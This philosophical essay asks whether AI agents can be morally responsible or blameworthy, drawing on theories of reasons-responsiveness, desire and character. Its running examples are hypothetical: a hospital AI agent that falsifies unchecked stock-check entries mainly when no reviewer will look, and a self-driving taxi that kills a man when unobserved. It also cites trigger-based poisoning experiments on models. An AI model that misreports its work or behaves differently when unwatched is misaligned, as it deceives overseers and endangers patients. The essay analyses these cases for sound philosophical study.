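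A functionalist would reply that responding as a moral agent does is all it takes to be one. Véliz answers that a program can follow only proxies for moral reasons. If its rule is to avoid making people cry, it will refuse to vaccinate children until someone adds an exception, and then it will fail at the next unforeseen case. Her answer fits programs with explicit rules better than language models, which can handle the vaccination case without a written exception. But training can also leave a model with a proxy, such as "be accurate where a reviewer will look", which would explain most of what the hospital agent does.

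Véliz also worries that people will escape blame for the harm their algorithms cause if everyone blames the algorithm. This is a good reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they aren't. Blaming one party doesn't have to excuse another. In law, for example, an accomplice can be guilty along with the person who committed the crime.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) denies that moral agency requires consciousness. He argues that people are competent at judging who is a moral agent even though they don't know who else is conscious, so consciousness can't be part of what they are judging. To meet the objection that people do know other humans are conscious, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. This doesn't answer a second objection, that a condition can be real even if it is hard to check, just as a mushroom can be poisonous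 before anyone has a test for the poison. The restriction also makes it less clear that people are competent judges, since whether they judge machines correctly is the point in dispute.

Sentience matters most for basic desert, because a being that can't suffer can't deserve to suffer. It seems less essential to understanding dishonesty, since an agent that has never been in pain might still grasp that a record is false and that someone will rely on it. Véliz could say that such an agent still wouldn't grasp why this matters to the patient. Kasirzadeh and McGeer ask whether people want wrongdoers to suffer partly so that the wrongdoers will notice and care about the harm. If corrective feedback could have the same effect on a machine, accountability might not require suffering, though Kasirzadeh and McGeer doubt that this would satisfy everyone.

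### Commitment

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that only an agent that can commit itself to a course of action can be morally responsible. Such an agent needs to regard its acts as its own and to have intrinsic intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. When a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog for her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is only faulty.

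Keshet groups language models with the thermometer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly by chance. The same request can therefore get different answers, but Keshet denies that this variation amounts to choice. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, reports a similar argument by Selmer Bringsjord about PERI, a robot that either held on to a globe or dropped it. Bringsjord held that a random element in PERI's program wouldn't make the decision free. Sullins replies that culture and brain chemistry shape human decisions too, so the argument would rule out people as well. This reply doesn't refute Keshet, who allows that a free act can have causes as long as the agent acts for reasons and owns what it does.

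As an example of missing commitment, Keshet describes a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justifies breaking them. People do this too, and it is usually called hypocrisy. He also makes the stronger claim that the model has no capacity to reconcile the two statements, which one could begin to test by showing it both.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a behavioural test of commitment. An agent committed to a norm may still break it, but must be ready to accept criticism and try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system has such a commitment if, when its internal limits change, it switches to a suitable strategy and so keeps following the norm as well as it can. Testers would not have to locate the commitment inside the system, just as they can test memory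 without locating it in the brain. The conditions under which the system stops adapting in this way indicate how strong the commitment is.

Suppose a deadline leaves the hospital agent less processing time. If it were firmly committed to accurate records, it would save time elsewhere or write "not checked". The real agent records a check it didn't do in 20 of 100 tasks, which looks more like a weak commitment than none. Keshet could accept that figure but deny that it measures commitment.

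In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) gives a functionalist reply. She thinks that critics who point to next-word prediction confuse what a model was trained to do with how it learned to do it. In her view, if predicting text well takes an internal model of the world, and that internal model plays the same causal role as human thoughts, then the system thinks. Keshet replies to functionalists that matching outputs don't show that anything has meaning for the system itself. But Sekatskaya's argument concerns the system's internal processes, and neither of them offers a direct test for such meaning. Keshet's account of training also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. He could still say that people chose the rewards, so any meaning came from them.

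Charles Taylor, whom Dai quotes, makes a related distinction about purposes. A computer counts as calculating the payroll only because somebody uses it for that, so its purpose is derivative. The false entries are hard to explain on this view, because neither the hospital nor the developer wanted them. They could be called malfunctions, like a wrong temperature reading, but they follow a pattern, since they save time and occur mainly where no reviewer will see them.

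### Asking for less

Sullins would not require most of these conditions. He asks whether a robot acts without anyone's direct control, whether its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm, and whether the behaviour makes sense only if the robot has a responsibility to someone. He allows that the robot's beliefs and intentions may be only apparent.

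The hospital agent chooses its own steps, and it meets the second requirement in both its good and its bad conduct. Staff would say that it caught dosing errors because it tends to look after patients, and that it made false entries because it tends to cut corners when nobody is checking. It is less clear that the agent meets the third requirement. Inventing a stock check suggests that it represents a check as due, but an agent that merely copied the form of earlier records would write the same thing.

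Sullins doesn't think that any robot of 2006 could do everything a human nurse does as a moral agent. He compares less capable machines that make dangerous decisions to guard dogs, and places most of the blame for what they do on the owner and operator. The comparison also shows a weakness in his second requirement. People readily say that a dog is disposed to bite strangers, and they muzzle it, but few think it has done wrong.

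Sekatskaya claims that current language models arguably already show some reasons-responsiveness. Their developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. When a friend asks for an opinion of a mediocre novel, for example, no fixed rule determines how much of the truth to tell. She argues that a model has to track and weigh people's reasons to handle such cases. She adds that a system able to respond to someone else's reasons might also respond to its own. That doesn't follow, because an interpreter can convey a client's reasons accurately without sharing any of them.

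She also requires only weak responsiveness, which Fischer and Ravizza considered too weak for moral responsibility. Her example is still a problem for Keshet's unqualified claim that these models don't evaluate reasons, because their answers change when the reasons change. Whether this counts as recognising the reasons is still disputed. Sekatskaya doesn't claim full agency for present models either. She calls them emergent agents and thinks that genuine agents would need lasting memory and a stable personality.

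### Which of the 1,000 tasks?

Suppose the hospital agent responds to moral reasons in the 900 ordinary tasks. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how reliably it appears in the right conditions, from its robustness, which is how wide a range of conditions brings it out. A dog that always sits for its owner but never for anyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a robust one. The agent's honesty is strong in the 900 tasks, but it isn't very robust, because it often fails in the other 100.

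The agent has shown in 900 tasks that it knows what a stock check is for, but this is weaker evidence that it is responsible in every task than a similar record would be for a nurse. A nurse who understands a rule on Monday still understands it on a busy Friday, so people are usually right to hold the nurse responsible on both days. An artificial agent's abilities can fail after a small change in conditions.

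On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, responsibility depends on the mechanism behind the particular act, so good conduct elsewhere counts only if the same mechanism produced it. The 80 honest entries under a deadline don't settle whether the agent was responsible for the 20 false ones. If random choices in generating the text decided which entries were false, no reason made the difference between the agent's honest and false entries. But if the agent falsified entries only for drugs that were probably in stock, it was weighing a relevant risk, however badly.

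The hospital could find out more by changing the reasons. Suppose it runs three more batches of 100 tasks, all with a deadline and no reviewer. The first batch is like the original tasks. In the second, each order says that the patient will be in danger without the drug. In the third, each order says that an auditor will read the log next week. The first batch again has about 20 false entries.

If the number of false entries falls to two in the second batch, the mechanism behind them responds to at least one moral reason, and the case for holding the agent responsible for the original 20 is much stronger. If it falls only in the third batch, the agent responds to the risk of discovery. People would have little sympathy for a man who lied only when nobody could check, because they would assume he knew he was doing wrong. But an agent could have learned the same pattern, without any idea of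 wrongdoing, from training that penalised only the false entries someone caught. If the number stays the same in both batches, there is little sign that the mechanism responds to reasons, and the agent may be responsible for its honest entries in the 900 but not for the false ones in the 100.

Under the last result, the agent would get credit for its good acts but no blame for its bad ones. People sometimes judge each other in a similar way, odd as this seems. If someone is sensible about everything except a phobia, her friends don't hold the phobia against her. We can blame a drunk driver for his earlier choice to drink, because he could respond to reasons before he started drinking. The hospital agent never chose to become an agent that falsifies records, so we can't blame it for an earlier choice.

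These verdicts depend on how one separates mechanisms, and Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for that. If the mechanism is the whole model, the 979 honest entries are evidence that it responds to reasons, and the agent is responsible everywhere. If the mechanism is "whatever produces false entries", it has never produced an honest one, and the agent is never responsible for a false entry. Choosing either description already settles whether the agent is responsible. Fleig-Goldstein thinks it isn't clear how to identify the mechanism behind an AI system's act at all. Internal evidence might help, such as the pattern of activity that Wang's team found in GPT-4o. If the developer found a pattern in the hospital agent that was active in the 20 false entries but not in the 80 honest ones, there would be some reason to treat it as a separate mechanism.

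The mechanism view is better than a single verdict on the whole agent because it requires evidence about the act in question. It also allows for degrees of responsibility, because receptivity comes in degrees, depending on how different the circumstances would have to be before the agent responded. An agent that stops falsifying when an order mentions a slight risk is more responsible for its other false entries than one that stops only when a patient is about to die. A mixed agent's responsibility can therefore vary from one mechanism to another and be partial within each.

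The table pairs each condition with the kind of responsibility it mainly supports. The pairing is rough because most of these philosophers write about moral responsibility as a whole.

| Condition | Responsibility it mainly supports | How contested for present systems |
|---|---|---|
| Morally significant choice | All moral kinds | Little, for agents that act in the world |
| Ability to judge the options | Answerability, accountability | Strongly: models can discuss right and wrong, but critics deny that they understand it |
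| Control over the act | Accountability | Moderately: Dai doubts that it covers more than single pieces of text |
| Weak reasons-responsiveness | Limited answerability | Moderately: Sekatskaya sees some of it, Keshet sees none |
| Moderate responsiveness, including to moral reasons | Answerability, accountability | Strongly: there is no agreed way to identify the mechanism |
| Intelligent capacity | Answerability | Open: Kasirzadeh and McGeer call learned abilities "blended" |
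| Sentience | Accountability, basic desert | Strongly, both on whether systems have it and on whether moral agency needs it |
| Intrinsic intentionality and commitment | Answerability, accountability | Strongly: Keshet denies both, while Fleig-Goldstein would test commitment by behaviour |
| Apparent predisposition to do good or harm | Attributability | Little as a description, strongly as a ground for blame |

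## Is an agent to blame when a bad disposition defeats a good one?

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some present or near-future AI systems can be to blame in the sense of attributability, because their acts can show something bad about them. They use "blame" to mean a negative judgment of the agent together with disapproval of what it did, which doesn't have to involve anger or any claim that the agent deserves punishment.

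### Travis and Tesber

In their main example, Travis is a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive around the man, stopping or turning back would take a lot of time, and his passengers are deep in conversation. He runs the man over.

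Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal, and it has learned the same lesson about traffic rules. It detects the man, registers that nobody is watching, infers that running him over is most efficient, and does so. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life, then Tesber is also to blame, unless someone can point to a relevant difference between them.

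They take their account of indifference from *In Praise of Desire* (2014), a book by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, which means for its own sake and not as a means to something else. An agent is blameworthy for an act if one of two facts explains why the act made sense from the agent's point of view:

- the agent has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or
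- the agent lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good.

The desire can be for everything that is right or for a part of it, such as telling the truth or relieving suffering. A combat drone whose only desire in battle was to kill people would be blameworthy because it wanted something bad. Tesber wants profit, which isn't bad, but it has no desire to avoid killing, and Altehenger and colleagues think this lack is enough to make it blameworthy.

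### Is "desire" only a metaphor?

One objection, which they associate with the philosopher Daniel Tigard, is that a taxi can be "indifferent" only metaphorically. They answer it by going through four theories of desire.

On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit, and this tendency doesn't depend on a more basic one. A critic could object that Tesber's representations aren't beliefs, because beliefs have to play a role in speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would also rule out desires in infants, most animals and some people with severe aphasia.

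On a related theory, teleofunctionalism, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour. In animals these functions come from evolution or learning, and in a machine they could come from learning or design. Arpaly and Schroeder hold a third theory, on which desires belong to a system that learns from rewards. If a man's dance partner smiles when he makes the right step, and seeing her smile strengthens his tendency to make that step, he desires her smile. Tesber desires profit in the same sense if representing a profit strengthens the tendencies that led to it.

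The fourth theory identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. It is the least favourable to Tesber, but Altehenger and colleagues treat the question as open because nobody has established which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

The argument works better for Tesber than for the hospital agent. Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber learns from its own profits, but a language model usually stops learning when training ends. On a strict reading of the reward theory, the hospital agent may have had desires only during training. The functionalist theory avoids this problem because the agent's dispositions remain after training. A teleofunctionalist might accept that the agent desires to keep honest records but deny that it desires to falsify them, if the falsifying was a side effect that training never rewarded.

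### When a missing desire explains an act

Tesber lacks countless desires, and most of them have nothing to do with the man's death. To pick out the relevant ones, Altehenger and colleagues use a test from Arpaly and Schroeder. It makes sense to say that the crops failed because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved the crops. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. In philosophers' terms, it rained in some nearby possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone without much else changing. By this test, a missing desire explains an act only if there are nearby worlds in which the agent has the desire and acts differently.

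Tesber passes this test because its programmers could have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned one in a different environment, and in either case it would have stopped.

Altehenger and colleagues use the same test against the objection that their theory makes toddlers and animals blameworthy. A dog that bites a visitor also lacks moral desires, but they argue that its biology prevents it from acquiring any. It therefore has no moral desires in any nearby world, and their absence doesn't explain the bite. Altehenger and colleagues say the same about toddlers. They add that even if the theory did imply that toddlers and dogs are blameworthy, this would be less troubling than it sounds, because toddlers and dogs would be blameworthy only in the sense of attributability.

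Oddly, the appeal to biology makes blame depend on how easily the agent could have been different. A taxi would be blameworthy if its makers could rewrite its goals in an afternoon, but it might be excused, like the dog, if the same goals were built permanently into its hardware. The appeal also fits badly with what Altehenger and colleagues say about psychopaths. They think, as many philosophers do, that Travis could be blameworthy even if he were a psychopath. But if a psychopath's biology prevents him from caring about others, there is no nearby world in which he does care, so the test would excuse him as well as the dog.

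Many people will find it absurd to blame a taxi. Altehenger and colleagues reply that if their conclusion is absurd, then either an important theory of blame or some influential theories of desire must be false, which would be interesting in itself. They are right, but this doesn't support their conclusion. Their better reply is that the conclusion is modest. They claim only that it is fitting to call Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, wherever its ruthlessness came from.

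### A taxi that cares a little

Altehenger and colleagues don't discuss a machine whose good desire loses to another desire, but their example is easy to extend. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tesber has an intrinsic desire not to kill and will give up to 40 dollars in fares to avoid killing someone. Tonight, stopping for the man would cost 60 dollars in fares, so Tesber runs him over.

This Tesber doesn't want anything bad or wholly lack the good desire, so the definition doesn't clearly cover it. One could blame it for wholly lacking another good desire, such as a desire to help people in danger. But almost everyone lacks some good desire, and it would be strange if blame depended on whether we counted concern for human life as one desire or two.

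The problem comes from a simplification that Altehenger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold that a person is blameworthy for a wrong act "to the extent that" it manifests a desire for the bad or an absence of desires for the good. They also hold that the stronger an agent's good desires are, the more good will it has. If we apply this to Tesber, it is natural to treat a weak desire as a partial absence. Tesber is then to blame for killing the man, but less so than the original Tesber, which would have killed him to save a cent.

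The test of nearby worlds supports this. Tesber's desire not to kill could easily have been worth 70 dollars instead of 40, and Tesber would then have stopped. So the weakness of that desire helps explain what Tesber did.

The weakness of the good desire should be measured against the standard of a decent driver, who wouldn't run the man over for any fare, rather than by how narrowly the desire lost. If the desire had been worth 59 dollars, it would have lost by a single dollar, but a taxi that kills a man for 60 dollars still places almost no value on his life. A desire worth 40 or 59 dollars therefore makes Tesber only slightly less blameworthy than having no such desire at all.

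The graded principle also brings back the problem about toddlers. A toddler who bites his sister usually cares about her a little, and he could easily have cared slightly more and not bitten her. If a weak desire can explain an act, his bite passes the test. Altehenger and colleagues would then have to accept that toddlers can be blameworthy in the sense of attributability.

A defeated good desire reduces blame less when an agent acts from malice. Arpaly and Schroeder discuss Huck Finn, who in Mark Twain's novel protects Jim, an escaped slave, although he thinks of Jim as someone else's property. According to a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they praise Huck because he acts from a desire for everyone to receive respect. Huck also wants to uphold the owner's claim, but this desire doesn't drive his act and so doesn't affect how we should judge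 it. By the same reasoning, a weak desire to spare civilians wouldn't make the combat drone's desire to kill them any less malicious. It would show only that the drone wasn't also completely indifferent to them.

Wilby's *Sinful AI* (2023) gives a reason to think that a little good will could make an agent more blameworthy. He argues that different situations require different amounts of regard for others. Helping a very vulnerable person can take exceptional sympathy, so we may excuse someone who lacks it, but it takes hardly any sympathy to see that torturing an innocent person is wrong. A sociopath can therefore have an excuse for minor slights but none for torture. Wilby applies this to AI systems with a weak capacity for empathy, but treats systems that can't engage in moral relationships at all as tools to manage and repair.

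On Wilby's view, the original Tesber may be just a dangerous tool, but the Tesber that would give up 40 dollars to spare a life may have enough regard for people to be fully to blame for killing one. This can be reconciled with the graded principle if the capacity to care determines whether an agent can be blameworthy at all, and the strength of its desires determines how blameworthy it is. But then the original Tesber would be blameworthy only if it counted as having a capacity to care because someone could have given it a good desire. The hospital agent is harder to place because a false stock check with a one-in-ten chance of harm falls between a minor slight and torture, and Wilby doesn't say how much regard such a case requires.

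### An overpowering desire

A good desire can also lose because the desire against it is abnormally strong. Arpaly and Schroeder compare two parents who leave their small children in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch a football match. Most people would think somewhat worse of the football fan. This is awkward for a theory that judges blame by the strength of desires, because the addict's desire for the drug seems to exceed the addict's desire to do right by more than the fan's desire to watch the match exceeds the fan's desire to do right.

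Arpaly and Schroeder reply that the addict's desire isn't as strong as it looks. They think addictive behaviour comes largely from habit, and that cravings are out of proportion to the desire behind them. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts both claims, since cruelty doesn't obviously become more excusable when it becomes habitual, and a strong desire would be expected to produce a strong craving. The reviewer suggests that people blame the addict less than the football fan because the addict's desire has overwhelmed his self-control, while people assume the fan had little self-control to begin with.

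Tesber's position could be like the addict's. Suppose its training rewarded profit far too heavily, so that it has an ordinary driver's concern for human life and an enormous desire for money. It might still stop when the delay cost 39 dollars and kill when it cost 41, because its choices depend only on the relative strength of the two desires. Nobody could tell from these choices alone whether it cared too little about life or too much about money.

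A third desire, for passengers' comfort, could help tell the two explanations apart. If Tesber also throws its passengers around to save a few cents, its desire for profit is probably abnormal. If it balances profit against comfort much as a human driver would, its concern for life is probably too weak. A Tesber with an abnormal desire for profit would have a stronger case for the addict's partial excuse.

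### A desire that goes silent

Now suppose Tesber has a desire not to kill that no fare could outweigh, but this desire has no effect in the dark when nobody is watching. It never competes with the desire for profit, so it doesn't lose to that desire.

The desire's inactivity passes the test of nearby worlds, since Tesber would have stopped if the desire had been active. But a blown fuse in the brakes would pass too, and that isn't a lack of good will. Altehenger and colleagues treat the test as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Their definition also requires the missing desire to explain why the act made sense to the agent. Running the man over makes sense given only the desires that are active in the dark, but not given everything that Tesber wants. Whether Tesber is to blame therefore depends on whether the inactive desire is really one of its desires.

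If the desire has no effect because nobody is watching, it was probably never a desire not to kill. A desire not to be seen killing would produce the same behaviour in front of witnesses, and that isn't a desire for anything good. Similarly, on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Huck would deserve no praise if he had acted only from a desire never to hand a friend to the authorities, because protecting a friend isn't always right. A Tesber that cares only about witnesses lacks the good desire and is as much to blame as the original.

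But the desire might have no effect because a fault in the night-vision software breaks the link between recognising a person and braking. Tesber then has the good desire, but the fault masks it, as packing masks a glass's fragility. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that on theories of this kind, a lack of control matters only because the act then doesn't reflect where the agent stands on questions of value. A killing caused by the software fault wouldn't reflect where Tesber stands. We could distinguish the two cases by keeping the lane dark and putting a visible security camera in it. If Tesber stops because the camera is there, the fault isn't in its night vision.

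Some real triggers don't clearly fit either description. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned fishing. Fishing has no bearing on whether it is wrong to harm people, so the trigger looks like a fault. But it may have activated a bad desire instead of silencing a good one, in which case the model could be to blame because that desire was bad.

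If warnings of danger to the patient in one batch of orders make the hospital agent's false entries much rarer, its concern for patients is active under a deadline with no reviewer, but too weak to prevent every false entry. If the warnings change nothing, the concern is either inactive or absent.

### Inner conflict

People often think better of someone who agonised over a wrong act than of someone who did it without a second thought. Arpaly and Schroeder explain inner conflict as a clash between desires, not as a struggle between reason and appetite. On their view, hesitation is a sign of good will only if one of the competing desires is good. The original Tesber might slow down in front of the man to work out whether the damage to its bumper would be worse than the delay, but this hesitation wouldn't count in its favour.

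An agent can also have good will without hesitating. Suppose two self-driving taxis each value a man's life at 40 dollars and avoiding a delay at 60. If one takes a millisecond to compare these values and the other takes ten seconds, they still care about the man equally.

*Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder 1999) gave conflict more importance. On its theory, how much an agent deserves praise or blame for an act depends on how well the motives behind the act are integrated into the agent's whole personality. Motives are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict with the agent's other deep beliefs and desires. A Tesber with a deep concern for life and an even stronger desire for profit would be less to blame than Travis, because its motive for killing would conflict with that concern. The desire worth 40 dollars is probably too shallow to make much difference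 on this theory.

Conflict between dispositions can also remove an excuse. If the hospital agent hesitated because it noticed the danger to a patient, it can't claim to have overlooked that danger. Hesitating doesn't make its will worse than that of an agent that noticed the danger and was unmoved, but it has less of an excuse than an agent that was unaware of the danger.

The good desire may also defeat the bad one. Suppose the hospital agent is tempted to falsify the stock check in all 100 tasks that have a deadline and no reviewer, and resists in 80 of them. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder could praise someone for restraining a bad desire, but might not be able to call that person virtuous if their ill will was stronger than their good will. The agent could likewise deserve credit for the 80 honest entries without being an honest agent.

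A language model's written signs of conflict are weak evidence of good will. Before making a false entry, the hospital agent might write that skipping the check could endanger a patient. A pharmacist who wrote this would probably feel torn, but the agent may only have learned that people tend to write this way in such situations. If the agent made fewer false entries as the danger grew, that would be better evidence of good will, even if it never expressed doubt.

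## Does an otherwise good character reduce the blame?

The hospital agent recorded 979 of its 1,000 stock checks honestly and caught 30 dosing errors that staff would have missed. If a pharmacist with that record made a false entry, her colleagues might say it wasn't like her. Someone who pleads that an act was out of character is asking others to judge it in light of the agent's other conduct.

### Hume's reason for leniency

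The philosopher David Hume gives this excuse a theoretical basis in *The same subject continu'd*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argues that an action is soon over but the person blamed for it remains, so the action counts against that person only if it came from something "durable or constant" in them. Otherwise the action may be bad, but the person isn't responsible for it.

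Hume thinks ordinary excuses fit this view. We don't blame people for harm they do by accident or in ignorance, because its causes are momentary. We blame them less for a hasty act than for a planned one, because a hasty temper "operates only by intervals, and infects not the whole character". Repentance ends the blame, especially if the person also reforms, because the act then no longer shows what the person is like. Kauppinen (2015), in *Character and Blame in Hume and Beyond*, also finds in Hume a practical reason for tying blame to character. Denouncing someone may change a lasting trait, but it makes little sense if the act didn't come from one and wasn't going to happen again.

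The hospital agent resembles the man with the hasty temper because its tendency to falsify is lasting but shows only when it faces a deadline and has no reviewer. On Hume's view, it could be to blame for its false entries, though perhaps less than an agent that falsified everywhere. But Hume is contrasting haste with deliberation, and an agent that falsifies mainly where nobody will check looks more calculating than hasty.

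Retraining could play the part of repentance. If it removed the tendency, Hume's view implies that the old false entries would stop counting against the agent. A clean record after retraining wouldn't prove that the tendency was gone, because the repaired models that Dubiński and colleagues tested still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cue.

Hume may not have required a lasting trait. Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and “Durable Principles of the Mind”*, argues that for Hume a single strong desire to murder is a vice, even in someone who never wanted to harm anyone before and never will again. On this reading, only a connected series of thoughts and feelings around the act has to be durable, and it might last just a few minutes. Hume would then offer little help to someone who pleads that a deliberate act was out of character.

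### The will behind a single act

Many philosophers think blame should depend on the will an agent shows in the act itself. Hartman and Matheson quote two examples in *The Out of Character Objection to the Character Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2022). In the first, from David Brink, Richard Herrin deliberately murdered Bonnie Garland. The murder was out of character, but there was no evidence that his understanding or self-control was seriously impaired, and Brink thinks it would be wrong to let him off. In the second, from Dana Nelkin, a highly conscientious person misses an appointment without a very good excuse. She is still to blame, however reliable she usually is.

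Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that anger at a wrongdoer can be justified even when the act reveals nothing significant about the quality of his will. Other philosophers look for something deeper than the will behind one act. As *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* explains, judging a person by an act can seem shallow if the act shows only a fleeting state that doesn't represent her.

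Kauppinen's solution is to distinguish two kinds of blame. Reactive blame consists of attitudes like resentment, through which we call on the wrongdoer to respond. Relational blame consists of withdrawing trust and goodwill. A wife may stop resenting her husband's affair years before she trusts him again, which suggests she was blaming him in two ways. Kauppinen once swore at strangers who pushed a wheelchair into a station elevator ahead of his pram. If this was unlike him, a bystander could still be indignant, but his friends would have no reason to treat him differently.

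On this view, an otherwise good character protects an agent mainly from relational blame. The hospital's decision about how far to trust its agent is a matter of relational blame, even for people who think resenting software is pointless. Whether the agent is protected depends on whether its false entries were out of character.

### What counts as out of character?

Hartman and Matheson distinguish seven senses of "out of character" and argue that in most of them the act still comes from the person's character. A woman raised among thieves may be inclined to steal before she ever does, so even her first theft can be in character. Sally, who is stingy on the whole but has a weak generous streak, draws on that streak when she pays for everyone's dinner. A man's racist tendencies can belong to his character even if he rejects them. A mild professor who berates a teaching assistant after a journal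 turns down his paper probably has a temper that only such setbacks bring out.

An act would be completely separate from the agent's character only if it were done for a reason unconnected to any of the agent's traits. Hartman and Matheson doubt that it is obvious that people ever act this way. They argue that familiar examples fail to show that responsibility doesn't require character, but they don't claim that it does.

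If they are right, the excuse hardly ever applies to a deliberate act. George Sher, whom Kauppinen discusses, objects that if there is a trait behind every possible lapse, everyone could be equally blameworthy. Kauppinen replies that blame targets only traits that have shown themselves in bad conduct. This protects people who never meet their trigger, but it leaves open how narrow a trait can be before it stops reflecting on the person. Hartman and Matheson require a trait to work across a broad enough range of relevant circumstances. The hospital agent's trigger, a deadline without a reviewer, comes up in one task out of ten, so it is hardly a freak combination of events.

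### People in a hurry

In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students told they had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 45 percent of those told to go straight over and 10 percent of those told they were already late. The topic of the talk, either the Good Samaritan or jobs, made no significant difference.

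Findings like this have led some philosophers to doubt that people have traits such as compassion or honesty that affect their behaviour in every relevant situation. Hartman and Matheson describe two alternatives to such traits. John Doris proposes local traits, which are tied to specific circumstances, so a man can be temperate in public but not at home. Christian Miller proposes mixed traits, which are broad but produce both good and bad behaviour. A mixed helping trait leads someone to help in many situations and fail to help in many others.

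Doris would presumably say the hospital agent has one local trait of honesty and another of dishonesty, while Miller's theory suggests it has a single mixed trait concerning records. The false entries are in character on both views, but Doris's description is more useful here because it lets us predict where the next false entry will occur. Miller admits that it is unclear what helpful or unhelpful behaviour would be inconsistent with a mixed helping trait, and a trait that is consistent with any behaviour doesn't explain much.

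Darley and Batson tested each student only once, so their study can't show how one person's behaviour changes from day to day. The hospital's log is better evidence of a local trait in this respect, because it records the same agent doing both kinds of task.

The late students may have an excuse that doesn't depend on their characters. If nine out of ten people fail to help when they are late, being late probably makes it hard to notice the man or to stop for him. *Situational dependence and blame's arrow* (2024) argues that people are unreliable at detecting circumstances that partly excuse those they blame, and so tend to blame without enough grounds or out of proportion to the fault.

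One could test whether the deadline excuses the hospital agent by giving careful pharmacists the same 100 tasks and deadline. If they falsified 15 checks, the pressure would explain much of the agent's conduct. The example assumes they would falsify none, so the deadline does little to excuse the agent.

### Where the false entries fall

A defender of the agent could point out that it falsifies only 2.1 percent of its entries. The table compares how those entries were distributed across tasks with how they would be distributed, on average, if every task had the same risk of falsification.

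| Conditions | Tasks | False entries | Rate | Expected with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline and no reviewer | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2.1 |
| All other tasks | 900 | 1 | 0.1% | 18.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 21 | 2.1% | 21 |

If 21 false entries fell at random among the 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least 20 landing in those 100 would be less than one in a billion billion. Someone who searches a log for patterns will always find a few by luck, but not one this strong. The hospital would still have to check that the 20 entries arose separately. If the agent made one false entry and copied it 19 times, for example, the calculation would exaggerate the evidence for a standing tendency.

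If the falsified entries clustered in tasks with a deadline and no reviewer, they point to a specific trait, and the average of 2.1 percent is misleading. The average also depends on how many of these tasks the hospital assigns. If half of the tasks were of this kind, the same agent would falsify about 10 percent of its entries, and if all of them were, it would falsify 20 percent. The agent would be no worse in those hospitals, so the average doesn't measure how good its character is.

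Suppose a club treasurer keeps perfect accounts for the money that auditors check, but takes cash from an uncounted tin on one Friday in five. The accounts don't excuse the thefts, because he was never likely to steal the audited money. Likewise, the agent's 899 honest entries in the other tasks don't excuse its false ones. The 80 honest entries under the trigger are more relevant, but one false entry in five is still a serious fault.

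The single false entry in the other 900 tasks is more plausibly out of character, though it could also be the first sign of a second, rarer trigger. The agent's good record mainly limits how far people should generalize from the other 20 false entries to the rest of its work. Pharmacists may have good reason to keep trusting its dosing alerts but stop relying on its unreviewed stock checks.

### Which side is the agent's own?

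The agent's defender could accept all of this and still say that the false entries don't reflect what the agent really is. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible only for acts that express a central part of their psychology, known as the deep self or real self. They disagree about what the deep self includes.

Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his addiction, struggles against it and always loses. He wants the drug, but he also has a second-order desire, a desire about his own desires, which is that the craving not move him. Because he identifies with his resistance and not with the craving, he plausibly isn't responsible for taking the drug. Gary Watson holds that a person's own standpoint consists of her values, which she expresses when she calmly judges what is worth doing. An urge can make her act against those values.

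Chandra Sripada thinks the deep self consists of what a person cares about. To care about something is to want it for its own sake and to want to go on caring about it. Someone who cares about a thing also tends to judge it good and to feel glad or sad depending on how it fares. An act expresses a care if the care helped to motivate it, whether or not the person was aware of this.

Huckleberry Finn is a difficult case for Frankfurt and Watson. When slave hunters ask who is on his raft, Huck's considered judgment is that he should give up Jim, but he puts them off with a lie about his father having smallpox. Arpaly and Schroeder call this inverse akrasia, doing the right thing against one's own moral convictions. Huck doesn't endorse the sympathy that stops him from giving up Jim. If only endorsed desires or considered values were his own, he would deserve no credit for protecting Jim, but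 most readers think he does. Sripada can explain why he would deserve credit, because Huck cares about Jim.

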